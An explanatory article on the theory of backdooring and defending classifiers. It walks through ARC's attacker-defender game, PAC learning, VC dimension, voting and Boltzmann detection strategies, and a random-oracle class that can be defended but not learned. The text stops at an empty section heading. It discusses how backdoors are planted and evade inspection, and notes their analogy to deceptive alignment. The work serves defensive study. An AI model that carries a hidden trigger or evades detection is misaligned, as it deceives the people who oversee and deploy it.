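# Can a class of classifiers be easy to defend against backdoors but hard to learn?

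## What does it mean to learn a classifier, and what does it mean to defend one?

A backdoor is a change to a machine learning model that alters its behaviour on inputs containing a secret trigger and leaves its behaviour on other inputs almost unchanged. For example, an image classifier with a backdoor might read road signs correctly except when they have a particular sticker on them. Most research on backdoors is experimental, with some researchers planting them in trained networks and others trying to find them. A smaller body of theory is about what any defender could achieve, for which kinds of classifier, and with how much computing time.

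*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reduced the problem to a game between an attacker, who tampers with a classifier, and a defender, who has to notice when the tampering takes effect. The rules of the game don't involve learning, but the paper proves that whenever a fast algorithm can learn a class of classifiers, a fast algorithm can also defend it. It also proves that the reverse fails in general, using classifiers that may be very slow to compute. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that the reverse still fails when every classifier in the class is quick to compute. Stating that conjecture exactly requires definitions of learning and defence.

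### Classes of classifiers

A classifier here is a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each input, which is a string of n bits. There are 2^(2^n) such functions, and most have no description much shorter than the full table of their 2^n values. A *representation class* is a far smaller set of classifiers, each described by R(n) bits, where R(n) grows only polynomially in n, so the class has at most 2^R(n) members. Boolean circuits with at most n³ gates form a representation class, and so do decision trees with at most n² leaves.

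A class is *polynomially evaluatable* if an algorithm given a classifier's description and an input can compute the output in time polynomial in n. Circuits and trees qualify. But a short description does not guarantee fast evaluation, since the description could be a row number in a fixed table of exponential size.

Real models output more than one bit. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a plain-language companion to the paper, suggests thinking of a 0/1-valued function as a larger model whose output we read one bit at a time.

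One very small class illustrates all the definitions. For each n-bit string a, the *indicator* of a is the function with value 1 on a and 0 on every other n-bit string. The string a serves as the function's description, so there are 2^n indicators, and evaluating one means comparing two strings.

### Learning from random examples

The standard account of learning goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which counted a program as learned if it had been acquired by any means other than explicit programming. Valiant's learner could draw random positive examples of a concept. It could also make what are now called *membership queries*, asking whether an input of its own choosing was a positive example. The basic version of today's theory, surveyed in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025), allows no queries and gives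 the learner random examples labeled positive or negative.

The learner knows a class F of functions, but not which function f in F labels the inputs or which probability distribution D the inputs come from. It can draw as many pairs (x, f(x)) as it has time for, with each x drawn independently from D, and then it outputs a hypothesis h. The error of h is the probability that h(x) ≠ f(x) for a new x from D. An algorithm is a *PAC learner* ("probably approximately correct") for F if, for every f in F, every D, every error level η and every failure level γ, its hypothesis has error at most η with probability at least 1 − γ. The class is *efficiently PAC learnable* if some PAC learner runs in time polynomial in n, 1/η and 1/γ and outputs a hypothesis that is quick to evaluate. The hypothesis need not belong to F. If the algorithm only has to handle inputs drawn uniformly at random, the corresponding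 term is *uniform-PAC learnable*.

To learn an indicator, the learner draws m = ln(1/γ)/η examples, rounded up. If one of them has label 1, its input must be a, so the learner outputs the indicator of a. Otherwise it outputs the function that is 0 everywhere. The all-zero function is wrong only at a, so it fails the test only if D puts probability above η on a. In that case, the chance that all m draws miss a is at most (1 − η)^m ≤ γ.

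Under the uniform distribution with n = 100, this learner will in practice never see the input a. It will return the all-zero function, which counts as a success because its error is only 2^−100. So a PAC learner can succeed without finding the one input where the function does something unusual. A backdoor trigger is such an input, which is one reason to doubt, at first sight, that learning has much to do with defence.

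Servedio gives a simple upper bound on the number of examples needed to learn a class. A hypothesis with error above η agrees with a random example with probability below 1 − η, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − η)^m. Summing over all |F| members of the class shows that with m = (1/η)(ln|F| + ln(1/γ)) examples, the chance that any member with error above η still fits the data is at most γ. A learner that outputs any member consistent with its sample therefore succeeds. Since a representation class has at most 2^R(n) members, a polynomial number of examples is always enough. The only obstacle to learning these classes is the computation needed to find a consistent member, since trying all 2^R(n) descriptions takes exponential time.

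The counting bound can also greatly overestimate how many examples are needed. For indicators it gives roughly 0.7n/η, while the three-line learner needs a number that does not grow with n. The *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension* explains the difference. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its members produce every possible 0/1 labelling of that set, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) illustrates this with intervals on the real line. Intervals can pick out every subset of two points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2.

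The VC dimension of indicators is 1. A single point x can get the label 1 (from the indicator of x) or 0 (from any other indicator), but no indicator gives the label 1 to two points.

Blumer and colleagues proved that a learner that always outputs a consistent member of a class of VC dimension d needs at most the larger of (4/η)·log₂(2/γ) and (8d/η)·log₂(13/η) examples. With d = 1, η = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, that is 562 examples, whatever n is. They also note that shattering d points takes 2^d different functions, so the VC dimension never exceeds log₂|F|, and for a representation class it never exceeds R(n).

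A small VC dimension does not guarantee fast learning, though. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) shows that, if NP problems take exponential time, then for every polynomial p(n) there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no fast algorithm can learn from fewer than about p(n) examples. An algorithm with unlimited time could learn the same class from a number of examples that does not depend on n.

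### Functions that look random

The claim that a class is hard to learn usually relies on cryptography. A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to invert on random inputs; multiplying two large primes is the textbook candidate. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist, because proving it would also prove P ≠ NP.

A *pseudorandom function* is a family of functions, one for each n-bit key. Each function is quick to compute, but no polynomial-time observer without the key can distinguish a randomly chosen member from a truly random function, even after seeing its values at inputs the observer chooses. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali introduced a construction of such families in *How to Construct Random Functions*, and it can be carried out if any one-way function exists.

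No fast algorithm can learn such a family. If one could, we could run it on an unknown function and test its hypothesis on a few fresh examples. If the function belonged to the family, the hypothesis would score well. If the function were truly random, its value at a fresh input would be independent of everything the learner saw, so the hypothesis would be right about half the time. The score would then distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one, which by definition no fast algorithm can do. Valiant made essentially this remark in 1984. The obstacle is again computation rather than data. The family has only 2^n members, so by the counting bound about (0.7n + ln(1/γ))/η examples determine a good approximation, but the learner has no fast way to find it.

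The *random oracle* is an idealisation of the same thing. In the random oracle model every algorithm, friendly or hostile, may query one shared function that chance has selected uniformly from all functions. Proofs become much easier, because the randomness is real. The catch is that no such object exists outside the model, and Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (2008), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, constructed encryption and signature schemes that are secure with a random oracle and insecure with any actual function in its place. (The schemes are contrived, as they say themselves.)

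Another difference between pseudorandom functions and random oracles matters more for backdoors. A pseudorandom function is guaranteed to look random only to observers who lack its key, while a random oracle is random to everyone. In the game below, both players work with full descriptions of functions, and the description of a pseudorandom function is its key.

### The backdoor game

The players know the class F and the tolerance ε. One round goes like this:

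1. The attacker, who knows the defender's algorithm, chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f in F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker looks at x* and chooses a backdoored function f*, which must also belong to F.
4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives. In the clean case it is f and a fresh random input x from D. In the backdoored case it is f* and x*.
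5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The backdoored function f* is *ε-valid* if it disagrees with f at the trigger x* and disagrees with f on a random input from D with probability at most ε. The defender wins if it accepts the clean function or rejects the backdoored one. In the backdoored case, it also wins automatically if f* is not ε-valid.

The defender's algorithm is called a *detection strategy*. Its input is the complete description of the function it was given, the accompanying bit string, and the numbers ε and δ. It can also draw random examples from D, labeled by that same function, because it would otherwise know nothing about D. It never gets a trusted copy of f for comparison. A class is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Random guessing wins half the time, so confidence ½ is trivial to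 achieve.

In the game with indicators, let D be uniform and let f be the indicator of a. The trigger x* almost certainly differs from a, so f(x*) = 0, and the attacker needs a member of the class with value 1 at x*. The only one is the indicator of x*. It disagrees with f at two strings, a and x*, so it is ε-valid as long as ε is at least 2/2^n. The attacker therefore nearly always has a legal move, but it is easy to detect. The defender receives a function together with the only string on which it outputs 1, which happens with probability 2^−n in the clean case. A defender who rejects whenever the output is 1 loses only when the randomly drawn string is a.

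Other distributions need more care. If D puts half its weight on a, the same rule wrongly rejects in a quarter of all rounds. The fix is to draw m = ⌈1/δ⌉ inputs from D and reject only if the output is 1 and the string in question is not among them. If a is common, it will almost surely appear in the sample, whereas a valid trigger has probability at most ε under D because f and f* disagree on it.

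In the clean case, the defender fails if x = a and the sample misses a, which has probability below 1/m, hence below δ. In the backdoored case, it fails if x* appears in the sample, which has probability at most mε, or if x* = a, which adds at most ε. Both failure probabilities are at most δ whenever ε ≤ δ²/3.

### Why the tolerance has to be small

A class is *efficiently defendable* if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every ε below 1/p(n, 1/δ), a detection strategy running in time polynomial in n and 1/δ wins with probability at least 1 − δ. The strategy for indicators meets this definition with p(n, 1/δ) = 3/δ². A class is *uniform-defendable* if the strategy is only required to work for uniformly random inputs.

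Without the cap on ε, which restricts the attacker, almost no class would be defendable, even by a defender with unlimited time. Suppose the class shatters a set of d inputs. The attacker makes D uniform over those inputs and chooses f so that its labels on them are independent coin flips. After receiving the trigger x*, the attacker switches to f*, the member of the class that has the opposite label at x* and the same labels on the other d − 1 points. The two functions disagree on a 1/d share of D, so the attack is allowed whenever ε ≥ 1/d. Flipping one random label leaves the labelling uniformly random, and x* is still uniformly random and independent of it. The pair (f*, x*) therefore has exactly the same distribution as (f, x), where x is a random input from D, and no detection strategy can do better than chance.

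For smaller ε, the attacker can run a weaker version of the attack in which D puts probability ε on each of d − 1 points and the rest on one harmless input. This limits the defender's winning probability to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, so confidence close to 1 requires ε well below 1/d, and higher confidence requires smaller ε. The VC dimension of a representation class is at most polynomial in n, so an ε that is inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ is small enough to rule out this attack, which is why p depends on both.

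ε is different from the error level η of PAC learning. A learner has to meet any η that the user demands, but may take longer when η is small. A defender has no guarantee to meet when ε is large, and gets no extra time when ε is tiny. If ε = 2^−n under the uniform distribution, f and f* differ on only one of the 2^n strings, and the defender still has only polynomial time. Sampling would almost certainly miss that string, but the defender does not need to find it this way because in the backdoored case the string is part of its input.

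### Why the trigger arrives between the two functions

The order of the first three moves looks like a technicality. It is what makes defence possible at all.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, ARC explains, it would look for two functions that agree almost everywhere and use a point where they disagree as the trigger x*. The rules would not distinguish the "original" function from the "backdoored" one, since the attacker could swap their names. A random trigger breaks that symmetry, but only if it is drawn after the attacker chooses the original function f. Christiano and colleagues use indicator functions and the uniform distribution to show what goes wrong if the trigger is drawn earlier.

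In this example, the attacker sees x* before choosing both functions. It lets f be the indicator of x* and f* the indicator of another random string x′. The two functions disagree only at x* and x′, so f* is valid for any ε of at least 2/2^n. In the backdoored case, the defender receives the indicator of one random string and a second, unrelated random string as input, and the function outputs 0 on that input. In the clean case, it receives the indicator of x* and a fresh random input, which is the same kind of pair. The two cases match exactly if, whenever x′ happens to equal x*, the attacker keeps f* as the indicator of x* and makes f the indicator of a different string. Every detection strategy therefore wins with probability at most ½.

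The attacker has removed a backdoor. The function f behaved unusually at the trigger, and f* behaves there as an ordinary function would, so the defender, given f* and the trigger, sees nothing unusual. When the moves are made in the proper order, the attacker can do this only if the random trigger is the one string where f was already unusual, which happens with probability 2^−n.

The class in this example has VC dimension 1, so a few examples are enough to learn it, and the three-line learner does so almost instantly. The defender can protect the class almost perfectly under one order of play and not at all under the other. Any link between learning and defence must therefore depend on the trigger being random. It is unclear how many real attacks meet that condition, since it fails whenever the attacker can choose the trigger.

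### Who has limited computing power

In the 2024 definition, the defender must run in polynomial time and the attacker faces no limit. Christiano and colleagues point out that "the attacker" is shorthand for a universal quantifier. Written out, the definition requires a single detection strategy that meets the same condition for every D and every f in F. For each x* drawn from D, the defender faces the f* in F that is worst for it, and its probability of winning, averaged over x*, must be at least 1 − δ.

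The definition of defendability doesn't limit the attacker's computation, so a backdoored function counts against a class even if finding it would take longer than the age of the universe. This makes a proof that a class is efficiently defendable strong, since it holds against every attacker, including ones with better algorithms than anybody has now. But a proof that a class is not defendable may be weak, if it relies on an attack nobody could carry out. ARC lists limiting the attacker's computation among the variants worth studying.

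PAC learning has the same asymmetry, since f and D can be worst-case and there is no limit on the time used to find them. The game also includes a choice of f*, which is made after a random draw and can depend on it.

### Why the defender gets an input

In practice, according to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the owner or an outside auditor typically searches for backdoors before deployment by examining the model's weights, activations and gradients. In the game, the defender also has the whole model but has to judge one particular input when it arrives.

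Indicator functions show how much seeing the input helps the defender. Suppose the attacker picks the string a uniformly at random and uses the uniform distribution over inputs. If the defender received only a function, it would get the indicator of a random string in both the clean and backdoored cases, and no amount of computation could distinguish them. When it also receives the input, the defender wins all but a 2^−n share of rounds.

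For richer classes there are also computational reasons. Christiano and colleagues chose detection at runtime because cryptographers had shown in 2022 how to plant backdoors that no efficient inspection of the model alone can reveal. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence. It considers sticker triggers, small patches of fixed pixel values that force a chosen output whatever the rest of the image contains. Deciding whether a given neural network with ReLU units (the standard piecewise-linear kind) has such a patch is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. This class contains questions of the form "is there a y such that for every z some easily checked condition holds?", where y is the patch and z is the rest of the image. No known polynomial-time algorithm answers all such questions, even with a black box that solves NP problems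 instantly. This is a worst-case result, so some methods might still work on most networks people train. Detection at runtime doesn't require searching for y, because it only checks the input it is given.

The check has to run on every input for as long as the model is in use. Christiano and colleagues argue that this drawback is acceptable when the attacker has one opportunity to modify the model, because a runtime check then amounts to letting the defender modify the model afterwards.

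The learner has to predict f on typical inputs without ever getting a description of it. The defender gets a full description of a function, which may not be f, and has to judge a single input that may be far from typical. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that, if one-way functions exist, some polynomially evaluatable class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable.

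## Does being able to learn a class let you defend it?

It does, and for a defender with unlimited computing time the VC dimension nearly settles how well. Christiano and colleagues proved, as Theorem 4.1 of their paper, that the highest confidence with which any detection strategy can defend a class of VC dimension d at tolerance ε is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)).

Here Θ(dε) means a quantity between two constant multiples of dε once d is large. The proof shows that some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε against every attacker. It also shows that, against any detection strategy, some attacker can limit the defender's probability of winning to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 or ½, whichever is larger. So confidence tends to 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d.

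The VC dimension of a representation class never exceeds its description length R(n), so a defender with unlimited time can protect any such class with confidence 1 − δ whenever ε ≤ δ/(15R(n)). This includes pseudorandom functions, which no fast algorithm can learn. When ε is a small enough inverse polynomial, the defender always has enough information to win, so any failure is due to limited computing time.

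The theorem guarantees much less for large models. ARC notes that the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. With a billion parameters, the bound 1 − 15dε is better than random guessing only if ε is below about one in 30 billion. ARC adds that VC bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks. The theorem's defence works by learning, so if learning works better in practice than the bounds predict, the defence does too.

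### Predicting one value of the original function

The defender receives a function f′ and an input x′, which are either f and a fresh random input, or f* and the trigger x*. To tell which case it is in, the defender only has to predict one bit, f(x′), the value of the original function at this input, and compare it with f′(x′). The two values agree in the clean case, because f′ is f, and differ in the backdoored case, because a valid backdoor changes the value at the trigger.

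The defense has to predict f(x′) without access to f. But f′ and f agree on all but an ε share of inputs, so the labels f′ gives to a modest random sample of inputs usually match those of f. A learner can use these labels to predict f(x′).

Christiano and colleagues use the term *prediction strategy* for an algorithm that takes some labelled examples and one unlabelled input and predicts its label. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published one in 1994 that uses m − 1 random examples to predict the label of another random input with error at most d/m, for every class of VC dimension d, every distribution D and every f in the class.

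*The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which works on a graph. Each vertex is one way that a member of the class can label m points, which are the m − 1 sample points and the test point. An edge joins any two labellings that differ at exactly one point. The algorithm gives every edge a direction in advance. The sample fixes every label except the one at the test point, so either one or two labellings fit it. If only one fits, the algorithm predicts the label it gives the test point. If two fit, an edge joins them, and the algorithm predicts the label from the vertex that the edge points to.

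Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that one can always choose the directions so that at most d edges point away from any vertex. Let v be the vertex with the correct labels. The prediction is wrong only if the test point belongs to an edge that points away from v, and at most d of the m points do. All m points are independent draws from D, so each is equally likely to be the test point, and the probability of an error is at most d/m.

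For indicator functions, whose VC dimension is 1, the graph is normally a star, with the all-zero labelling in the middle and an edge from it to each labelling with a single 1. If every edge points to the all-zero labelling, the algorithm predicts 0 for any input it has not seen. A defender that compares this prediction with f′(x′) rejects exactly when x′ is missing from the sample and f′(x′) = 1, which is the simple rule that already works for indicators.

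An ordinary learner, which outputs any member of the class that fits the sample, has a standard error bound of order (d/m)·log(m/d), and the extra logarithm would carry over into the theorem. The graph method avoids the logarithm, and *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview* (2026) uses that method for the same reason.

The bound d/m holds only on average over samples. Aden-Ali and colleagues refuted Warmuth's conjecture that the method is also reliably accurate from one sample to the next. Their counterexample uses indicators and the all-zero function, with samples of size k drawn from 2k equally likely points. With badly chosen but legal edge directions, about one in every 2k samples gives a predictor that is wrong on half the inputs. This does not hurt the defender, because the proof of Theorem 4.1 uses only the average.

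### Why the defender takes a vote

A larger sample gives a better prediction, but it is also more likely to include an input where f and f* disagree, and one wrong label can be enough to spoil the prediction. With a single sample of m − 1 examples, the chance of including such an input is at most (m − 1)ε, while the chance of an honest misprediction is at most d/m. With the best choice of m, the defender's overall failure probability is at most about √(2dε). Voting brings that down to order dε, a large improvement when dε is small. The full strategy is:

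1. Let m be the smallest whole number above 1/(5ε).
2. Draw m − 1 fresh examples from f′ and use the graph method to predict the label of x′.
3. Do this r times with independent samples.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from f′(x′), and accept otherwise.

In the clean case, each prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m, so the expected share of wrong votes is at most d/m. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean μ is at least t with probability at most μ/t. With t = 1/2, the defender therefore rejects a clean function with probability at most 2d/m.

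In the backdoored case, a vote can fail in two ways. It is *contaminated* if its sample includes an input where f and f* disagree. It is *mistaken* if the predictor would get f(x*) wrong even with the correct label from f on every sample point. For half the votes to be wrong, at least a quarter must be contaminated or at least a quarter must be mistaken.

Each vote is contaminated with probability at most (m − 1)ε, which is at most 1/5 by the choice of m. The samples are independent, so we can apply Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent events is likely to stray from its mean. The probability that a quarter or more of the votes are contaminated is therefore at most exp(−2(1/4 − 1/5)²r) = exp(−r/200). The defender can make this probability as small as they like by increasing r, the number of votes.

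Adding votes does not help in the same way with mistakes, because all the votes are on the same input, and some inputs are hard to predict from almost any sample. For example, the indicator of a is 1 at a, but if a is rare under D, nearly every sample will not contain it and nearly every vote will be 0. The proof therefore uses Markov's inequality, which shows that the chance that a quarter or more of the votes are mistaken is at most 4d/m.

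This step depends on the attacker fixing f before the trigger is drawn at random from D. Whether a vote is mistaken depends on f, the trigger and the sample points, but not on f*, so on average the predictor does as well at the trigger as at any other random input. An attacker who could choose the trigger would choose an input where the predictor fails.

The clean and backdoored cases are equally likely, so the total failure probability is at most

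½ · 2d/m + ½ · (4d/m + exp(−r/200)) = 3d/m + ½ exp(−r/200).

Since m is greater than 1/(5ε), the term 3d/m is strictly less than 15dε. If r is large enough, the whole sum is also less than 15dε, which proves the guarantee.

Take d = 100 and ε = 0.00001. Then m is 20,001, and each vote uses 20,000 examples. A vote is mistaken with probability at most 0.005 on average and contaminated with probability at most 0.2. With 3,000 votes, which use 60 million examples in total, the contamination term is small enough to ignore. The defender then wrongly rejects at most about 1% of clean functions and misses at most about 2% of backdoored ones, so its confidence is at least 0.985. The best single-sample version would use about 4,500 examples and guarantee a confidence of only about 0.955.

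ARC calls the strategy "distillation plus ensembling", since the defender trains new models on the outputs of the suspect one and lets them vote. When ε is small compared with 1/d, a backdoored function has to be "strange", in the authors' word, and refitting it from a few samples gives something more normal. (Whether refitting would also remove a fault that came from ordinary training is a separate question.)

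### Why no defender can do much better

The other half of the theorem needs an attack that works against every detection strategy. The weaker version of the shattered-set attack is enough, with probability ε on each of d − 1 rare inputs, the rest on one harmless input s, and coin-flip labels on the rare inputs. (If (d − 1)ε exceeds 1, the attacker spreads D evenly over the d − 1 inputs instead.)

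In the game as defined, the attacker chooses a specific f, but the proof can use a random f instead. If a defender wins only 90% of the time on average over the possible choices of f, then it wins at most 90% of the time against at least one of them.

If the trigger is s, the attacker gives up, so the defender is always right to accept s. On the rare inputs the defender can only guess, because it cannot detect that one random label has been flipped. It therefore wins with probability at most 1 − p/2, where p = (d − 1)ε is the total weight of the rare inputs.

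For d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, this limit is about 0.9995 and the vote guarantees 0.985. The best possible confidence is somewhere between the two, but the theorem does not show where. The gap matters more when ε is larger. With d = 100, the voting guarantee is no better than guessing once ε reaches 1/3,000, but this attack does not reduce the defender to guessing until ε reaches 1/99.

### An argument from data poisoning

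The voting argument comes from work on a different attack. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an adversary who tampers with a learner's training data to cause an error on one particular input. One of its examples is a loan applicant who alters a bank's training set to get one application approved. The adversary sees all n training examples and the target input, and may replace up to a fraction η of the examples. The learner sees the altered data and does not know which input is the target.

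Hanneke and colleagues refined a technique in which the learner splits the training set into blocks, trains a separate predictor on each and takes a majority vote. They use about 7ηn blocks with at least 1/(7η) examples in each. The adversary can replace only ηn examples, so it can tamper with at most a sixth of the blocks. The graph method has error at most 7ηd when trained on an untouched block, so by Markov's inequality the chance that a sixth or more of the predictors would be wrong without any tampering is at most 42ηd. Otherwise, fewer than a third of the votes are wrong even after tampering, and the majority is right. They also proved that, except for trivial classes, no learner can guarantee an error below a constant multiple of ηd.

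Christiano and colleagues kept the graph method, the majority vote and the use of Markov's inequality from Hanneke and colleagues' result on poisoning. They could not apply that result directly, because a backdoor attacker changes the function and leaves the sampling alone. A poisoner can look at the training set and spread its replacements over as many blocks as possible, so Hanneke and colleagues had to count damaged blocks in the worst case. A backdoor attacker chooses where f and f* disagree before the defender draws its samples, so the samples hit those disagreements only by chance and Hoeffding's inequality applies. The defender can also draw as many new samples as it likes, whereas a poisoned learner has to divide up a fixed training set. The defender then compares the winning label with f′(x′) to decide whether to reject, while a poisoned learner outputs the winning label.

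*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* uses relearning for a different purpose, to recover the trigger rule. A procedure that installs such a rule through poisoned labels is itself a learner for that rule, so a defender with as many labelled observations can run the same procedure.

Both voting proofs assume that some member of the class fits the clean labels perfectly. For data poisoning, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that without this assumption, the best achievable error beyond that of the best member of the class rises from order dη to order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. If dη is 0.001, it rises from about 0.001 to about 0.03, ignoring constants. Learners also need randomness to achieve this, since Hanneke and colleagues had shown that an adversary can defeat any deterministic learner. The learner of Chornomaz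 and colleagues picks each hypothesis with a probability that falls exponentially with its error on the data. A similar idea gives a second way to defend against backdoors.

### Resampling near the given function

Christiano and colleagues call their alternative the Boltzmann strategy, after the distribution in physics under which a state's probability falls exponentially with its energy. Distance replaces energy here. Write |h − g| for the probability that h and g disagree on a random input from D, and fix a prior distribution P over the class. The defender draws one function h from the class with probability proportional to

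P(h) · exp(−m|h − f′|),

and accepts if h(x′) = f′(x′). A larger m keeps h closer to f′. The number m plays roughly the part of a sample size, since h and f′ agree on m random inputs with probability (1 − |h − f′|)^m, which is close to exp(−m|h − f′|) when the distance is small.

The strategy works because the attacker has little influence over this distribution. Replacing f with f* changes the distance to any h by at most ε, so each weight, and therefore the sum of the weights, changes by a factor of at most exp(mε). A function's probability is its weight divided by that sum, so it can rise by a factor of at most exp(2mε). With m = 1/ε, this bound is e², or about 7.4.

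Suppose the defender could draw h from the distribution around f. The probability that h disagrees with f at a random trigger would then equal the average distance between them. In the backdoored case, the defender has to draw h from the distribution around f* instead, which makes disagreement at most 7.4 times as likely. This bound holds for every input, even though the attacker chose f* knowing the trigger. The remaining step is to show that functions drawn from the distribution around f are close to f on average.

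With a suitable prior, the average distance is at most of order (d/m)·log(m/d). To build it, draw m inputs from D, pick uniformly at random one of the labellings the class can give them, and take any member that produces it. A class of VC dimension d can label m points in at most about (m/d)^d ways, so this procedure picks the labelling of f with probability at least about (d/m)^d. A member that agrees with f on m random points is almost always close to f, so the prior gives the functions near f a total probability of at least about (d/m)^d. The exponential weights can make up for this factor of about (m/d)^d, whose logarithm is d·log(m/d), once the other functions are further from f than about (d/m)·log(m/d).

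Setting m = 1/ε gives a confidence of 1 − O(dε·log(1/(dε))), so the Boltzmann strategy matches the vote except for a logarithmic factor, which is about 7 when dε = 0.001. The factor appears because exponential weighting only makes a hypothesis less likely when it contradicts an example, as if every label had some chance of being wrong, while a learner with m clean examples can discard that hypothesis. Christiano and colleagues also show that for some classes, whatever the prior, the average distance is of order (d/m)·log(m/d) for some f. A proof that bounds the average distance therefore cannot remove the logarithm, though the strategy itself might do better than its proof shows.

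The authors nevertheless find this strategy more promising for real backdoors. It needs one draw, while the vote has to relearn the function a number of times that grows like log(1/(dε)). An approximate version could also avoid training from scratch by randomly perturbing the given network's parameters. The defender can also check how reliable the method is for the particular function it was given, which can provide a useful guarantee even if the worst-case bound for the class is useless. If functions drawn around f′ are close to f′ on average, then functions drawn around f are close to f, up to a constant factor and an extra term of order ε.

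### Polynomial time

The graph method is too slow for an efficient defender, because finding suitable edge directions takes exponential time. But the voting proof uses only two facts about the predictor, its sample size and its average error. A fast PAC learner can take its place, and this gives Corollary 5.2 in the paper of Christiano and colleagues: *every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable.*

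To reach confidence 1 − δ, the defender runs the PAC learner for each vote on examples from f′, with error and failure levels both set to δ/12, and evaluates the resulting hypothesis at x′. When the labels are the correct ones from f, the learner fails with probability at most δ/12, and a successful hypothesis is wrong at a random input with probability at most δ/12. A vote is therefore wrong with probability at most δ/6 on average, and this bound replaces d/m in the earlier proof.

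Let q be the number of examples the learner uses at these settings, which is at most polynomial in n and 1/δ. A vote is contaminated with probability at most qε, so requiring ε < 1/(5q) keeps this probability below 1/5. The definition of efficient defendability allows this cap on ε, with p(n, 1/δ) = 5q. The defender sets the number of votes r to the smallest whole number above 200·ln(1/δ), which makes exp(−r/200) less than δ.

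The rest of the calculation is as before. The defender rejects a clean function with probability at most 2 · δ/6 = δ/3. It accepts a backdoored one with probability at most 4 · δ/6 + exp(−r/200), which is less than 2δ/3 + δ. The average of these two probabilities is less than δ, as required. The total running time, which is r times the learner's plus the time to evaluate the hypotheses, is polynomial in n and 1/δ.

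In the proof for a defender with unlimited time, the sample size grew like 1/(5ε). At ε = 2^−n, that would be about 2^n/5 examples, far too many for an efficient defender. The written proof of the corollary keeps the choice m > 1/(5ε), but the defender should stop at the q examples that the learner needs. A smaller ε then only makes contamination rarer.

The general method can use far more examples than necessary. For indicators with δ = 0.01, the three-line learner needs 8,509 examples to reach error and failure levels of 1/1,200, and the defender needs 922 votes, each with its own set of examples. That takes about 7.8 million examples in total and tolerates ε up to about 0.000024. The simple rule for indicators reaches the same confidence with 100 examples and tolerates a slightly larger ε, up to 0.000033.

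Switching to a PAC learner can also shrink the tolerance. Suppose a class has VC dimension 100 and a fast algorithm can always find a member that fits the sample. For confidence 0.985, the sample bound of Blumer and colleagues gives about 8.5 million examples per vote, so the corollary requires ε to be below about one in 43 million. With the graph method and unlimited time, an ε of one in 100,000 was small enough. Both tolerances are inverse polynomials, which is all the definition of efficient defendability requires of them.

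The proof never changes the distribution D, so it also works when inputs are always uniformly random. Every efficiently uniform-PAC learnable class is therefore efficiently uniform-defendable. So one way to prove that no fast algorithm can learn a class is to prove that none can defend it.

The strategy needs only random examples from f′ and the single value f′(x′), so it would work equally well if a black box supplied them. The game also gives the defender the complete description of f′, which the proof of Corollary 5.2 does not use. The defender could use it to compute the function anywhere or to inspect how f′ arrives at its value on x′. A class with no fast learner might still have a fast defence, but that defence would have to do something other than relearn the function from random examples.

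## Is there any class that can be defended but not learned?

Some classes can be defended but not learned if the functions are allowed to be slow to compute, or if every algorithm can consult a random oracle. Christiano and colleagues prove both versions, the second as Theorem 5.3 of their paper. The defender in their proof doesn't try to learn anything.

The class has one function f_K for each n-bit key K, and f_K(x) is the oracle's value at the 2n-bit string formed by writing K followed by x. Computing it takes one query, so the class is polynomially evaluatable given access to the oracle. Each pair of key and input gives a different query, so the 2^n functions are as unrelated as separate tables of coin flips. According to the theorem, this class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable for all but a vanishing share of oracles.

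### A defender that accepts everything

The defence is to always accept. This is correct for clean functions, and the defender also wins if f* is not ε-valid, so it loses only when the coin selects the backdoored case and the attacker has found an ε-valid f* for the trigger. If a random trigger allows a valid backdoor with probability τ, the defence therefore wins with probability at least 1 − τ/2.

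Under the uniform distribution, τ is almost certainly zero. Two random functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so no two members of the class are within a small ε of each other.

Other distributions need more care, since D could be concentrated on a few inputs where two functions happen to agree. An input with probability above ε cannot be a valid trigger, because a disagreement there would exceed the tolerance. To beat the defender, the attacker must therefore put a total weight of more than 2δ on inputs of probability at most ε each. Two random functions typically disagree on about half of that weight. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that they disagree on a weight of less than ε is at most exp(2 − δ/ε).

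There are fewer than 2^(2n−1) pairs of keys, so the chance that at least one pair is within ε is at most 2^(2n−1) · exp(2 − δ/ε). For n = 100, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.00005, this bound is about 10^−26.

### Why no learner succeeds

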